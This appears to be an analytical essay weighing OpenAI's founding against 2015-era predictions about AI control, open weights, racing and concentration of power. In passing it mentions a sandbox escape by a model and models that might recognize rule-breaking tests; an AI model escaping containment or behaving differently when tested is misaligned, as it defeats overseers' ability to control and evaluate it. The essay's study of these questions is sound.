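This looks like the combination Alexander didn't analyze, where AI is hard to control but advances slowly enough for people to respond. His reader Daniel had expected early failures to give governments a reason to regulate, and something like that may be starting. That September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that laboratories could not deal with the risks alone and called for common safety standards, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control*. But Alexander's answer to Daniel still applies, since some failures may appear only in systems clever enough to invent new options.

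Altman has moved toward Alexander's view on this question. His 2015 answer about Dr. Evil assumed that people could control their own AIs, but in his April 2026 essay *Our principles*, he wrote that AI's "emergent behaviors will become increasingly difficult to predict".

One incident can't show whether control is hard in general. Researchers could learn more by giving each new generation of models the same incentives to break rules and counting how often they do. A falling rate would be reassuring if the models couldn't recognize the test. But Alexander's argument was mainly about systems smarter than their overseers, and conclusive evidence about those might arrive too late to use. OpenAI now wants laboratories to agree on limits to AI's capability, and Constantin reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

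### Openness

OpenAI stopped publishing its strongest systems. It released the language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. From GPT-3 in 2020 onward, it let people use its best models but did not release their weights, the numbers a network learns in training, which let anyone who has them run the model. It has since published the weights of some weaker models. This is close to what Sutskever proposed in his email of January 2016 and very far from what Altman had promised Levy.

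OpenAI therefore never tried the policy that Alexander attacked, but others have tried something like it. As of late 2026, Chinese developers release the strongest open-weight models, which are some months behind the best closed ones. In Alexander's example, Dr. Good needed three years for testing and had a five-year lead. Today, a careful laboratory that keeps its best model secret has only months before anyone can download a comparable one. Keeping OpenAI's best models closed has gained less time than Alexander hoped, although it may have gained some.

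Altman now calls OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry". He credits it with leading OpenAI to what he calls iterative deployment, releasing each level of capability so that society can get used to it before the next. He is right about GPT-2, but the model was far too weak to test an argument about superhuman AI. Almost everyone in 2015, including Krakovna and Bostrom, thought early openness was fairly harmless.

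The sandbox escape better illustrates what was at stake. OpenAI could pause work on its most capable models because it controlled them. If it had already published their weights, it could have stopped only its own tests.

OpenAI has meanwhile become more open about how well its models work. Naam thinks it has set the standard for publishing data on real-world use, and criticizes Anthropic for releasing much less. Anthropic described its redactions to METR as aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is much the same reason Alexander gave for secrecy.

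To find out whether open release is worth its risks, researchers would have to compare the harm people do with open and closed models of similar ability. That is difficult because nobody can monitor every downloaded copy of an open model the way a company can monitor a model it runs.

### Racing

On 12 September 2026, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* reported that Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, were urging caution. Many people feared that companies were racing to build powerful AI while safety measures lagged behind. OpenAI was also delaying its public share sale.

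These calls are good evidence that a race exists. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and argued for shared rules so that cautious laboratories would not be left behind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this problem mathematically in 2013. Yet OpenAI paused without waiting for its competitors to agree. This better fits the later model by Fudenberg and Koh, where a leader stops when its technology gets too far ahead of safety.

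The calls are not evidence that OpenAI's founding caused the race, because Altman and Amodei could have made them whether OpenAI had started the race, joined one already under way or only made it somewhat worse. Within a week of the launch, before OpenAI had published any research, Alexander had heard that competition was heating up.

Two later events support Hoffman more directly. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021, so the launch eventually led to two leading competitors. And after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed to release its own chatbot. But neither event followed automatically from founding a nonprofit in 2015, because OpenAI might have kept Amodei or not released its chatbot if it had made different choices.

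Christiano had hoped that a well-meaning newcomer would make coordination easier. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits is the kind of behavior he had in mind, though Constantin points out that it leaves out who would check that laboratories obeyed and what would happen if one did not. The proposal also came eleven years after the launch. Internal records from Google and DeepMind would be better evidence of OpenAI's effect than public appeals, because they might show which projects managers sped up or released early because of OpenAI, but most of the public emails come from OpenAI's side.

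### Concentrated power

In 2015 Musk and Altman wanted many people to have AI so that no single AI could dominate. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote instead, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that competition between companies "helps prevent a concentration of power". They also proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

The second idea is a bigger change than it may seem. Altman told Levy that he feared one AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, but the new limits concern the gap between AI and humans rather than the gap between one AI and its rivals. A thousand equally matched superintelligences would have satisfied Altman in 2015, but could far exceed the limit he and Brockman now want. Alexander and Bostrom had both worried about that case.

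OpenAI still talks about spreading power. Altman prefers a future in which people hold power in a decentralized way to one in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also describes broadly distributed power as safer. But OpenAI mainly distributes access to a system that it runs and can change or withdraw. Altman seems to recognize this difficulty, since he wants democratic processes, and not only AI laboratories, to make the key decisions about AI.

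Altman has also qualified his old answer about Dr. Evil. He writes that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, and that society as a whole will need defenses that work regardless of the pathogen. Commenters on LessWrong had brought up the risk of biological weapons in the first week after the launch. Altman also imagines periods when OpenAI would have to give users less power for the sake of resilience.

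A few companies have systems of similar strength and keep the best ones private, so neither of the extremes Altman described to Levy has happened. Among the writers of 2015 and 2016, Hibbard came closest to describing this with his "few large AIs".

This balance may not last if AI research speeds up. At METR's current doubling time, a developer that is three months ahead has a time horizon about 1.8 times as long as its closest rival's. If progress became twice as fast, the same three-month lead would make it 3.2 times as long. A leader's advantage could therefore grow even if its lead in months stayed the same. To learn whether Musk and Altman were right to fear a single dominant AI, we would have to track the gap between the top two developers, including their unreleased models.

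### A world without OpenAI

So far we have compared what people expected with what happened. To judge the launch itself, we would need to compare 2026 as it is with 2026 as it would have been without OpenAI. Nobody can observe that other 2026, so any estimate has to start from what others were already doing.

OpenAI probably added little to the speed of the field in its first few years, because other labs were already doing a lot. DeepMind had been trying to build general AI since 2010 and had Google's money behind it from 2014. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol three months after OpenAI's launch, too soon for OpenAI to have made much difference. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design on which OpenAI built its GPT models. Without OpenAI, most of its first researchers would presumably have worked on AI somewhere else, as Sutskever was already doing. The nonprofit's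 $135 million was a small sum for Google.

Its later influence is harder to dismiss. OpenAI trained transformers with increasing amounts of text and computing, and in 2022 it released a chatbot to the public. Google had the transformer design, the computers and an unreleased chatbot, which it might have held back for years without outside pressure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without OpenAI the boom in language models would have started two years later. Chips would have kept improving in the meantime, so developers would have made up perhaps half the lost time, and AI would now be one year behind where it is. At the rate of growth METR currently measures, the best models would manage tasks that take people about half a working day instead of a working week.

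A year is twice the six months that Bostrom's hypothetical team needed to make its AI safe. But safety researchers would have gained less than a year of useful work, because many of them study language models and would have had weaker ones to study. Google, with no strong rival, might also have moved more slowly and kept more of its failures private. Hoffman would have welcomed the slower pace, but Musk founded OpenAI partly because he didn't trust DeepMind to operate without a strong rival.

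When two teams reach the same result at about the same time, it probably would not have come much later with only one of them. The Navier–Stokes problem is an example. Hours before OpenAI announced its solution, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted about the progress he and Alpöge had made, according to Computational Complexity. The two efforts were not fully independent, since Buckmaster had been in touch with OpenAI. By 20 November he and Alpöge had a stronger result than OpenAI's, according to Williams. So without OpenAI in September 2026, the solution might have come only a couple of months later. But Alpöge works at Anthropic, which might not exist without OpenAI.
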